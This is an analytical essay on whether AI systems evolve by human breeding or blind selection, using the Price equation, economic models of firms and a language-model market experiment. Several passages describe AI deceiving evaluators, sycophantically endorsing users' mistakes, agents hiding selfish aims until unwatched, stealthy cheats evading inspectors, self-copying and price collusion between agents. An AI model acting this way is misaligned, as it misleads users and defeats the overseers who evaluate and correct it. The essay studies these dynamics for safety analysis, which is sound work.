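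Developers can select for controllability as well as intelligence, but Müller and colleagues think there is a trade-off between usefulness and control. An agent that asks permission before every purchase is easy to supervise, but customers may prefer one that finishes the job without asking. Whether developers preserve control therefore depends on how much usefulness they will give up for it, and competition could reduce that amount. Farm animals are a poor guide here because an obedient ox is usually also more useful.

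The two sides classify the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system of coding agents, differently. A program picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version. The new version may also be better at writing further versions. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry considers it breeding because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

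Boudry's description seems right for coding skill. But if the agents that score best also tend to hide their errors, hiding errors will spread even though nobody made it a criterion. So people who set the criteria don't necessarily choose every trait that results.

### What breeders can't see

In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeding could go wrong even if people kept control of reproduction. They call the evaluation of complex AI "phenotypic", meaning that people judge systems by their outward behaviour without understanding what produces it. Such evaluation can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

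Testing can miss rare failures that occur many times once an assistant is widely used. Suppose that in one conversation in a million, an assistant gives instructions that could kill the user. If a developer tests it in 100,000 independent conversations, the chance of seeing even one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The assistant would fail about 100 times in 100 million conversations after release. The developer would need about three million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, even if test users behaved like real ones.

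In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that evaluation will probably be phenotypic, meaning based on observable traits, and that this is "not without risk". He adds that all breeders worked this way until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years by observing them, without knowing about genes. Darwin noticed the same limit: "Man can act only on external and visible characters".

Dog breeding shows that breeders can succeed without understanding what they breed. It is less reassuring about rare failures, because one exceptionally dangerous puppy in a million is only one dangerous dog, while a flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy. The same unusual request might trigger that flaw in thousands of places on the same day. Customers eventually test a model far more thoroughly than its developer can, but they find its failures by experiencing them.

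Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that people applying this principle tend to ignore what is lost by forgoing a technology, and he cites opposition to nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. He allows that catastrophic risks might deserve an exception. Müller and colleagues also report that AI systems have already copied themselves without anyone telling them to, which could let them escape the breeder scenario.

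### An agreeable assistant

Suppose a company offers two versions of an assistant. The candid version endorses 10% of its users' mistakes, and the agreeable version endorses 30%. Users want a pleasant assistant, but they don't want to be told that a faulty tax return is correct. They rarely notice the false reassurance, so they find the agreeable version nicer and renew their subscriptions to it more often. The company runs more copies of whichever version gets renewed, so the agreeable version leaves 10% more copies each month.

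Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, explains the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of any trait:

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average change during copying

Here *z* is the trait and *w* is a variant's fitness divided by the population's average fitness. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term, which Harris calls the mutation term, is zero if the company copies each version exactly.

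If the two versions start out equally common, they endorse 20% of mistakes on average. The covariance is about 0.48 percentage points, so the average rises to 20.48% in the first month. It reaches about 28% after two years and continues towards 30%.

The equation would give the same result if users knew about the false reassurance and liked it, or if the population were bacteria. Telling breeding from blind selection therefore requires knowing why the covariance exists. In this case, users chose pleasantness, and false reassurance came with it.

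This counts as breeding under Boudry and Friederich's test because people control which version gets copied. But no one considered false reassurance when choosing between the versions, so selection on that trait was blind. The two descriptions are compatible because one concerns who controls the copying and the other concerns what those people know. Darwin's term "unconscious selection" fits this middle case best. It also fits the breeding of pugs, whose breeders wanted flat faces and produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

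Boudry mentions unconscious decisions when he describes early breeding, and he accepts that pressure to make AI helpful has made it annoyingly sycophantic. He treats this as a side effect of domestication, which is fair, but it makes domestication less reassuring. If breeders can produce a harmful trait while selecting for helpfulness, the fact that they want harmless AI isn't enough to show that they will get it.

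Some evidence suggests that pleasantness and false reassurance go together. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research in which optimising models for human approval made them more sycophantic and less accurate. They give this as an example of correlated traits, where selection on one also shifts the other. The research concerned training rather than competition between finished products, so it doesn't show how strongly customers select for sycophancy.

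Findings about parasites are more relevant to the false reassurance than to the pleasantness. As with a parasite, the outcome depends on whether harming the user reduces the number of copies of the assistant. Suppose some users of the agreeable version discover an expensive mistake each month and leave, on top of the usual cancellations. With its 10% advantage, the version would still gain share unless more than about 9% of its users left for this reason each month, since 1.1 × 0.91 is roughly 1. Users who never discover the mistake, or who blame themselves for it, don't count towards the 9%.

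But people, unlike a parasite's host, can change what they select for. If the company checks the assistants' answers against known facts, it will see the difference between the versions and can withdraw the agreeable one. Unconscious selection then becomes methodical. Boudry says that AI companies already retrain models when they notice deception. However, a company has less reason to look for a trait that raises its income, and customers may not be able to detect it themselves.

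### Models of imperfect choice

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that Hendrycks had offered no formal model of how people choose between AI systems. Cowen wanted a model in which people copy and recommend the systems that please them, and can use incentives to get good work from AI, as employers do with staff. He thought AI would therefore evolve to please people at first, but was unsure what this would mean over time.

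In Harris's model, AI programs design their own successors, and people choose how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That amount is the program's fitness. Even with people making this choice, average fitness can fall, because a program that does well on its tasks may design poor successors. Harris shows that fitness will approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a faithful line of copies.

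High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. Harris considers programs that can increase their fitness by deceiving their evaluators. If evaluators allocate computing power according to the sum of a program's real ability and the credit it gains by deception, a program with 8 units of ability and 3 of deception gets more computing power than an honest one with 10 units of ability. In the long run, selection favours both ability and deception, so people get programs that are skilled at their work and at misleading them.

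Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. This would help where a computer can check the answers, as it can with many programming problems. It would help less with advice or companionship, because success there depends largely on the user's judgement. A company could test whether an assistant's advice is true more easily than whether taking it made someone's life better.

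In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated a similar problem, in which tests judge models imperfectly. Each simulated model held several "beliefs", and each belief had one score for how good it looked on a test and another for how much good it did. Models that looked better left more copies. Eicher called a belief deceptive if it looked good but did harm.

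The results depended mainly on how closely the two scores matched. When they were unrelated, about 35% of beliefs were deceptive at the end, compared with an expected 25% or so at the start, by Eicher's formula. When they matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. Selecting more strongly on the test scores made the population settle sooner but had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs, so stricter breeding does little to reduce deception if the test is flawed.

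In another version, Eicher drew the beliefs from three groups, one designed to be deceptive. When that group supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, about 32% were deceptive at the end. These figures aren't quite comparable, since the second also includes harmful beliefs from the other groups that looked good on the test. Deception fell significantly only when Eicher let new beliefs arise by mutation, improved the evaluators, and updated the tests over time. Eicher used abstract scores rather than real models, but the results illustrate why a breeder who never changes the test may keep breeding traits the test doesn't detect.

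In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a population whose members choose between two actions. In each generation only one action succeeds, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 70% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 70% of its members choose it. Some members fail in every generation, but the lineage always survives.

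Lo and Zhao then let AI agents generate variants of themselves and keep those that an evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator has the wrong target, the population approaches that target, and generating more variants gets it there faster. Suppose the evaluator favours choosing the first action 90% of the time, when 70% would maximise growth. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the lineage's logarithmic growth rate falls by 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. Its typical growth factor per generation is then about 14% lower than it could be, even while its scores improve.

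Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error in this model, though perhaps slowly. Lo and Zhao's correction works because failures leave fewer descendants. A market might also correct the error if customers left systems that served them badly, but customers who never connect a bad outcome with their assistant would not leave because of it.

All of these models simplify the people who choose among AI systems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models how human and AI populations affect each other's growth, acknowledges that the organisations that develop and deploy AI may mediate selection on it. A company can keep an unpopular system for strategic reasons, or withdraw a popular one because it fears a lawsuit. Companies that act as breeders in this way are therefore hard to represent with a single fitness score.

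### Danger without selfishness

Much of this exchange concerns whether selection will make AI selfish. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao state a different view in the title of their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues list them among those who warn that AI may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways.

Selection for agreeable assistants can do harm without making them selfish. An agreeable assistant needs no wish to survive and gains nothing from overlooking an error in a user's tax return, but if many assistants endorse mistakes, users could make worse decisions about their money or health. Boudry and Friederich's argument that breeders don't favour selfish AI counts against Hendrycks's forecast of AI that seeks power for itself, but it doesn't address this kind of harm.

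The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, in *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), objects to all biological metaphors for engineered systems. She argues that people have a different kind of responsibility for what they can engineer than they have towards true evolution. A company could indeed try to excuse a harmful product by saying that it evolved. But explaining a product by selection doesn't remove responsibility for it. Breeders are responsible for pugs that struggle to breathe, even though they only wanted flat faces, and they are more responsible once they know the cause.

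### Measuring the difference

Rana and Singh propose that regulators assess how capable an AI deployment is of evolving, in addition to assessing its abilities and biases. They would look for five properties:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting its instructions or merging models.
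- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, engagement, sales or success at evading controls.
- It has access to an environment beyond itself, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record the descent of prompts, memories, merged models and other parts that later versions can inherit. Release would depend on fixed limits. For example, an agent could not acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision, and its developer would have to be able to revoke each variant.

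These checks, especially the one on autonomous copying, would help detect a move from the breeder scenario towards the ecosystem scenario. They would be less useful for the agreeable assistant. The company copies it deliberately and supervises the whole process, but the assistant could still meet every limit on release while becoming steadily more sycophantic. The list also groups test scores with success at evading controls, although developers choose test scores as a criterion and hardly any would choose evasion.

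Records of which versions led to which could fill part of this gap. If a company had them and knew how often each version endorsed users' mistakes, it could estimate whether the more sycophantic versions left more descendants. It could then tell a random half of its customers how often each version endorses mistakes, and compare their choices with the other half's. If the informed customers switched to the candid version, that would be good evidence that the uninformed ones had been selecting for false reassurance without meaning to.

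## What selection does to a population of agents that plan

Economists have argued since 1950 about whether selection can explain the behaviour of firms, given that firms plan. The same question arises for AI agents that plan.

### Firms that plan

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists can predict which kinds of firm will become common without knowing what any manager is thinking. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the profits came from careful reasoning or from luck. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where there will still be traffic, even though none of the travellers knew.

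For a more realistic example, suppose wages rise and every employer tells an interviewer that they haven't changed the size of their workforce. Firms that already had few workers per machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine, although no individual firm has changed.

Alchian accepted that managers plan. He added foresight to his model later and argued that it often changes less than one would expect. When the future is uncertain, capable people with the same evidence reach different conclusions, and their choices together may look random. Profits and losses then determine which choices persist. In his scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

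However, the sorting is only relative. Alchian compared it to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. Competition among AI agents would likewise favour those that did better than their actual rivals, who might all plan poorly.

The economist Edith Penrose replied to Alchian in 1952. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she held that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common. She thought firms and organisms have too little in common, because a firm's growth depends on what people intend. Liberty Matters' *The Centrality of Human Purposiveness* (2017) quotes her observation that economists took their analogies only from the part of biology in which organisms have no motives or their motives make no difference.

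Penrose also thought that calling innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained. Before a profitable product can spread, somebody has to notice that people might want it. The Liberty Matters essay adds that such discoveries change prices, which help determine which firms survive. Planners can therefore change the conditions of selection. For example, an AI agent that found a much cheaper way to handle insurance claims could make a whole class of competing agents unprofitable.

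Some of Penrose's objections were political. She worried that biological language makes the growth of firms seem inevitable and distracts from ethics and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller's comparison of a large business to a prize rose, which a gardener can grow only by sacrificing the buds around it. Levallois reports that she became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics late in life. She told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion, and she had come to think that human deliberation itself needs explaining.

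Alchian and Penrose were partly answering different questions. Alchian mostly explained why some existing practices spread, while Penrose asked where new practices come from. Alchian himself wrote that how common a behaviour becomes depends on how likely someone is to try it and how likely it is to survive once tried. Selection can't spread a manipulative sales prompt that nobody has written, however profitable it would be.

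### Whether markets reward accurate planning

If copies of an agent inherit its way of planning, competition may favour the agents that predict best. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have studied when competition favours the investors who predict best.

In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) summarise their 1992 result that markets favour whichever investment rule makes a trader's share of total wealth grow fastest, and that this rule need not be rational. Suppose two traders repeatedly bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The accurate trader spends 60% of their money on tickets that pay out on heads and 40% on tickets that pay out on tails, while the mistaken trader spends half on each. The ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the mistaken trader's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, after each head and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, after each tail.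 The ratio therefore typically grows by a factor of 1.2⁰·⁶ × 0.8⁰·⁴, or about 1.02, per toss. If the traders start with equal wealth, the accurate trader typically has 100 times as much after about 230 tosses.

If the accurate trader instead spends 5% of their wealth on living between tosses, while the mistaken one spends 1%, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.02 × 0.95/0.99, or about 0.98, so it falls by about 2% per toss. The accurate trader's share of the wealth then shrinks towards zero, because lower spending can outweigh the advantage of accuracy.

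In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied markets where traders also choose how much to save. Which traders survive depends on whether markets are "complete", meaning roughly that traders can buy a claim on any possible future event. In complete markets, only beliefs and patience determine survival. Among equally patient traders, those with accurate beliefs eventually hold all the wealth, regardless of how willing they are to take risks.

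In incomplete markets, traders with accurate beliefs can lose out. Blume and Easley describe traders who are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Realistic traders may respond sensibly to that price by spending more now and saving less, and in the long run their low savings eliminate them from the market.

Similar problems arise for firms. Blume and Easley describe Dutta and Radner's finding that firms that maximise their expected profits are not the most likely to survive. Such a firm pays out so much in dividends that a run of losses can bankrupt it. Inefficient firms can also drive out efficient ones, because profits depend on prices, and prices shift as some firms grow and others shrink.

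These results support the view that selection can act on planners. Thomas Norman showed that, under certain assumptions about traders, their shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics, a standard equation for how fitter types spread through a population. But the results also make it harder to predict which planners will prevail. Markets for AI services are far from complete, since users can rarely buy a contract that pays out if an assistant's advice proves wrong. A company that spends all its revenue on running more copies of its agents might displace one that has better agents but pays its profits to shareholders.

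### Selection and planning in one equation

It is tempting to treat selection and planning as rival explanations, so that evidence for one is evidence against the other. The Price equation, which Harris uses to study AI programs that design their successors, shows how both can contribute to the same change. If one counts the copies that each variant leaves, without first dividing by the average, the equation is:

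change in mean trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is a variant's trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w* across the population. Δ*z* is the difference between a variant's trait and that of its copies.

The covariance term measures selection. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against the trait. If every variant has the same value of the trait, the variance is zero and there is no selection on it, even if a variant with a different value would have done better.

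The other term is the average change between parent and copy, weighted by how many copies each parent leaves. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* notes that this term is usually close to zero in genetics, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random with respect to usefulness. The term can be large when developers plan. For example, a developer who makes each new version of an agent a little more honest than the last changes the trait during copying.

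Suppose a population of sales agents varies in how much the agents extract from users, on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of them extract 0.2 and leave 1.0 copies each, and half extract 0.6 and leave 1.4 copies each. The mean trait is 0.4 and the mean fitness is 1.2. To find the covariance, multiply each agent's trait by its fitness, take the average, and subtract the product of the two means:

(0.2 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.4)/2 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04

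Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.2 gives 0.033, so if the copies are exact, mean extraction rises from 0.4 to about 0.433 in one generation. Now suppose developers revise every successor to extract slightly less than its parent.

| Revision to every successor | Change from selection | Change from revision | Total change in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.033 | 0 | +0.033 |
| Extracts 0.02 less | +0.033 | −0.020 | +0.013 |
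| Extracts 0.05 less | +0.033 | −0.050 | −0.017 |

Selection favours extraction equally strongly in all three cases, but with the larger revision the agents become less extractive on average. Someone who knew only which agents were leaving the most copies would wrongly predict an increase.

The reverse mistake is to infer selection from a trend. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* reports simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learned from five singers of the previous generation. In one simulation, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot some details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In a third, learners preferred teachers with complex songs but forgot so much that their own songs were still simpler. Songs became simpler in all three, and the graphs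 of average complexity look almost the same. But selection explained the trend only in the first simulation. It was absent in the second and favored complex songs in the third.

The same doubt applies to the trend towards permissive licences on Hugging Face. To separate the two terms, we need to know each version's trait, how many successors it had, and what traits those successors had.

Gardner describes the equation as a mathematical identity, true by definition of any change from one generation to the next, so it doesn't predict the future by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. For selection to settle which traits prevail among AI systems, the equation's selection term would have to be larger than the changes made during copying,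 and remain so for many generations.

Whether that happens depends on what the planners do. They may supply better variants, imitate winners, protect a trait that selection would otherwise remove, or agree to limit competition.

### Supplying better variants

In *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive*, Mesoudi (2021) argues that people direct cultural variation in several ways, and that this doesn't invalidate evolutionary theories of culture. He disagrees with both sides of a long-running debate. According to him, many scholars reject these theories because people create new ideas and tools on purpose, whereas mutations are blind, and some defenders answer that cultural variation is blind too. He thinks researchers should pay more attention to where variation comes from.

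Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, distinguishes cultural selection, in which some variants become more common than others, from biased transformation, in which people change what they pass on in a consistent direction. The two processes correspond roughly to the two terms of the Price equation.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference between AI's evolution and typical natural selection is likely to be that intelligent agents direct AI's evolution. They expect human designers to direct it at first and perhaps self-improving AI later. AI already helps to design its successors. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a language model writes each new version of a coding agent.

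If designers are trying to produce whatever the market rewards, planning favors the same changes as selection and mainly makes them happen faster. Suppose one random edit in a thousand gives a prompt a 10% advantage over its rivals. In a large population, a single copy with that advantage has about a 9% chance of taking over, so the useful edit has to appear about 11 times on average before it succeeds, which takes about 11,000 random edits. A designer who foresees the advantage can write the new prompt once and install it in a thousand copies, which makes its loss by chance very unlikely. We can still use selection to predict which prompt will win, but a forecast that assumes random edits will greatly overestimate how long it takes.

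Agents that plan can also reach designs that selection on small random changes would probably miss. Alchian described a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can climb to the top of one rock but may be unable to reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down or jump to another rock. Blind selection has a similar difficulty when a better design requires several changes that are each harmful alone, but a designer who understands the whole design can make them together. So if a parasite has never evolved some strategy, it would be risky to conclude that AI agents won't adopt it. The strategy might benefit parasites too but be out of reach of their mutations.

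Selection is less useful for predicting how agents will change when designers want something that the market doesn't reward. AI could make designers' influence more uniform across companies. If several companies used the same model to write training data for their next agents, and that model tended to make agents more cautious, agents at all those companies might become more cautious together, even if cautious agents attracted fewer customers. The cause would be a bias in how agents are copied, rather than selection by the market.

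### Imitating winners

Companies copy rivals that seem to be doing well. Whether this counts as selection or as planning depends partly on what we take the replicator to be. Suppose ten firms each use one sales prompt, and five of the prompts extract 0.2 from users while the other five extract 0.6. Two of the firms at 0.2 notice that the firms at 0.6 earn more, and they switch to a 0.6 prompt. Mean extraction rises from 0.4 to 0.48, although no firm has closed.

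If the individuals are firms, each firm continues as exactly one firm, so they all have the same fitness and the selection term is zero. The whole change of 0.08 comes from firms revising their practices. If the individuals are prompts, the five extractive prompts have become seven and the five gentle ones have become three. Their fitnesses are 1.4 and 0.6, the covariance is 0.08, and selection accounts for the whole change. Both calculations are correct, but the one for prompts is more useful for predicting which prompt will spread.

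*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* also treats preferential copying as similar to selection. Copying a preferred variant changes how common it is without changing the variant, so it works only when there is more than one variant to choose from. The paper contrasts this with guided variation, in which people modify what they have learned and so can change a population even if everyone starts with the same practice.

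Selection predicts the result of imitation fairly well when imitators copy the features that made a rival successful. Selection may even work faster through imitation than through bankruptcy, since a firm can change its prompt in an afternoon. But imitators often see who succeeded without knowing why. Alchian illustrates this with a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Some players would therefore stay ahead for their whole lives by luck alone, and anyone who copied their habits would gain nothing.

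The same mistake is easy to make in AI. Suppose the leading base model succeeded because of its price, but other developers copy its chatty manner. Chattiness will then spread without having helped anyone, and once it has spread, it will look necessary for success. In the Price equation for manners of speaking, the chatty manner does leave more copies, but one could have predicted this only from what developers believe about chattiness, not from how customers respond to it.

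Alchian adds that firms imitate partly to avoid blame, since a manager who follows common practice has an excuse if it fails. Imitation also produces novelty by accident, because a firm that copies a rival imperfectly may end up with something better. Agents that plan can therefore produce blind variation as well as directed variation.

Agents that respond intelligently to the market may also fail to displace those that don't. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) models a population in which some players always choose the best reply to what the population did in the previous period. Others inherit a "dominated" strategy, one that does worse than some alternative whatever everybody else does. The optimisers don't necessarily drive out the players with dominated strategies. Their rule can fail when the best response to last month's market is a poor choice this month. An AI agent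 with good foresight might avoid that mistake, but one that copies recent winners would not.

### Protecting a trait from selection

Human breeders can preserve a trait that would disappear in the wild, and AI developers can do the same. In the worked example, making each successor extract 0.05 less than its predecessor outweighed selection for extraction. The revision would keep outweighing selection in the long run if every developer kept making it and no new variation arose. The population would become more uniform as the more extractive agents replaced the others, so the selection term would shrink towards zero, while each revision would still reduce extraction by 0.05.

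The result is different if some developers refuse to make their agents extract less. Suppose that 99% of agents now extract 0.2 and leave 1.0 copies each, while one company's agents, the remaining 1%, still extract 0.6 and leave 1.4. The extractive agents then reach half the population after about 14 generations. Developers also vary in their willingness to revise agents downwards, and here the unwilling ones gain market share. Selection therefore gives us reason to expect that restraint by some developers will fail if it loses them enough customers. We can't predict from selection what happens if all of them show restraint, because that depends on their reasons for it and whether those reasons last.

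AI agents might also protect their own traits. An agent that helped design its successor could try to give it the same aims. This would oppose deliberate changes by others, but it wouldn't protect the aims from selection. If the successor is an exact copy, the revision term is zero and only selection is left. An honest agent that passed on its honesty perfectly would still become rarer if dishonest agents attracted more customers. To keep honesty common, it would also have to increase the number of honest copies, perhaps by working so well that customers stayed.

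An agent can shield an aim from selection by not acting on it. Suppose half of a company's agents want to serve users and the other half want to acquire money for themselves. The second group can foresee that the company would withdraw any agent it caught stealing, so they behave exactly like the first group. Both groups attract the same number of customers and are copied equally often. The covariance between aim and fitness is therefore zero, and selection does not change how common each aim is, although chance still can.

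In this case, we can use selection to predict how the agents behave, but not to infer what they want. A more dangerous example is a planner that is waiting until it no longer needs its host.

However, concealment may make an agent perform worse. Having to keep checking whether the company is watching could slow it down or cause mistakes that sincere agents don't make. Even a small disadvantage would create a covariance between sincerity and fitness, and sincere agents would become more common. With a 1% advantage per generation, they would need about 460 generations to go from half the population to 99%. That would take about 230 years for base models that change twice a year, but only about 15 months for prompts that change daily.

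### Agreeing to limit competition

Planners can also change which traits selection favors. Suppose all the companies in the example agree that no agent may extract more than 0.2. An agent that extracted 0.6 would leave 1.4 copies instead of 1.0, so every company has a reason to cheat. If nobody enforces the agreement, we would expect selection to undo it, just as one company's refusal undid the restraint of the rest.

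Enforcement can reverse the advantage of cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating variant with probability *q* in each generation and withdraw all its copies before it can be copied again. Its expected fitness is then 1.4 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 1.0 if *q* is above about 29%, so selection favours compliance above that threshold. One can still use selection to predict which agents will spread, but only after accounting for the rules that planners have made.

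The same enforcement favors agents that are hard to catch. If the detection rate *q* is 40%, an ordinary cheat has an expected fitness of 0.84 and dies out. A stealthier cheat that is half as likely to be detected has a fitness of 1.12, so it spreads. To stop it, the inspectors would also have to detect more than 29% of stealthy cheats, and they might not know that such cheats existed. Müller and colleagues fear this pattern when they compare attempts to control AI with the use of antibiotics, but it would occur here only if someone supplied the stealthier variant and its developers kept copying it.

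Agreements can also harm users. Pilgrim and colleagues mention an experiment by Tian (2026) in which a language model wrote strategic guidance for two AI agents selling goods in a market, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices. If competing agents did this in a real market, a user who left one expensive agent would find the others equally expensive. Agents would then no longer face the loss of customers that might otherwise restrain them.

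How an agreement affects users depends on who makes it. An agreement between developers and users to limit extraction could protect users, while an agreement between sellers to keep prices high would harm them. So it isn't safe to assume that competition makes AI systems exploitative and that cooperation between them makes them kinder.

Penrose's objection is strongest for agreements like these. Two strains of virus can't negotiate a limit on how fast they multiply. Predicting whether companies or AI agents will reach an agreement requires studying what they want, what they can verify and whether they trust each other. Once they have reached one, studying selection helps predict whether it will survive cheating.

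### When every planner chooses alike

Suppose every agent in the population extracts 0.6 from its users. Each one works out that this will soon provoke new regulations and cuts its extraction to 0.3. The mean has halved, but selection did not cause this. All the agents had the same trait value beforehand, so its variance was zero, and therefore so was its covariance with fitness. Predicting the change would have required knowing how the agents reason.

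Selection can't correct a shared mistake either. Blume and Easley point out that if no firm maximises profits, the market can't select one that does. Similarly, an agent that extracted 0.4 might attract many more customers than one that extracted 0.6, but if all the agents are convinced that 0.6 is best, none will try 0.4, and the mistake can last indefinitely. Customers might abandon such agents altogether, but then the whole population would shrink and the remaining agents would still extract just as much.

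Planners can become alike without copying each other. *Culture without copying or selection* describes "convergent transformation", in which people alter what they learn in similar ways. Like a bias in mutation, this makes some new forms more likely than others, whether or not they are better. If everyone who retells a story tends to drop the same confusing detail, the detail disappears even if listeners enjoy both versions equally.

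Agreement among planners may be more common for AI agents than for firms. Alchian's argument depends on planners disagreeing, because selection can only act on choices that differ. Human managers disagree partly because they have different experience and temperaments. Thousands of agents built on one base model share the same training, so they may well draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. If the developer updated the model, their conclusions could also all change at once. A population of millions might then contain hardly any variation in the decisions that matter most.

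Complete uniformity is unlikely, though, because agents have different prompts, tools and customers, and language models often give varied answers even to identical questions. If a few agents still extracted 0.6 after the others had cut to 0.3, selection could begin again, favouring those few if higher extraction was still an advantage or removing them if the new regulations were strict enough. But agents that reason alike might also keep becoming uniform again, because each one that noticed the few doing well could decide to imitate them.

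Past selection may also explain why the agents now reason alike. Perhaps several base models once competed, and the one that survived tends towards caution. Showing this would require evidence that cautious models gained users because of their caution. Blume and Easley recount a similar argument by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Some economists justified the assumption that firms maximise profits by saying that other firms would fail. Koopmans objected that if selection was their reason, they should model selection itself. For AI, this would mean modelling which variants exist, how many copies each one leaves and how designers change them, instead of assuming that the surviving agents behave as selection would favour.

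## Experiments that put software and language-model agents under selection

Researchers can test what selection does by building a small population, setting a rule for which members get copied, and recording what changes. They have done this since about 1990 with programs simpler than language models, and several groups have recently done it with language models themselves.

### A market for arithmetic

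Pilgrim and colleagues built a market in which twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for money. A typical question was 60,494 × 65,125 − 15,306 × 43,936. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, an agent lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the token market, errors were free, but an agent paid one unit for every token it wrote. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

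An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, a program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had a language model rewrite the survivor's prompt "with variation". Each market had ten runs of 25 rounds.

Ten further runs were neutral, with no money or bankruptcies. Each round, the program replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents.

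| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

At first, the average agent lost money quickly in both markets. In the accuracy market, it got 63% of its answers wrong and lost 0.63 × 500 − 100 = 215 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. Agents there broke even at 80% correct, and the final population did much better. In the token market, agents broke even at 100 tokens, and the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end. Agents only had to do better than their rivals, as in Alchian's race.

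The neutral runs matter because a language model that rewrites prompts may push them in one direction whether or not the market rewards that change. Accuracy rose in these runs. There were only ten, so the rise could be due to chance (*p* = 0.117 after correcting for multiple tests), or the rewriting may have tended to make prompts more thorough. In the Price equation, that would be a change during copying rather than selection.

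Selection clearly explains the results in the token market, where accuracy and token use both ended far below their levels in the neutral runs. It also explains at least part of the rise in accuracy in the accuracy market, which finished 27 percentage points above the neutral runs. That gap may understate the effect of selection, because the accuracy market replaced fewer than 20 agents per run, compared with about 50 in the neutral condition, so the accuracy market's prompts were rewritten fewer times. The accuracy market's higher token use was not clearly different from the neutral result.

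The agents' family trees support the same conclusion. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent at the end descended from just one of the twenty founders. This never happened in the neutral runs, although agents were replaced at almost the same rate. Part of the difference may come from drawing parents from only five agents, which would reduce the number of surviving lineages even if profits were random.

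### Traits that move together

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though mistakes were not rewarded. Language models tend to do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so prompts that discouraged this also caused errors. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and another included "Silence is mandatory". Prompts in the accuracy market contained advice such as "Double-check your calculations".

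Across 1,751 agents in this model, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was nearly as strong in the neutral runs, at 0.78, so selection didn't create it. In the token market, an agent's fitness depended only on how much it wrote, and writing less raised it. The agents that wrote least also made the most mistakes, so fitness covaried negatively with accuracy, and accuracy fell.

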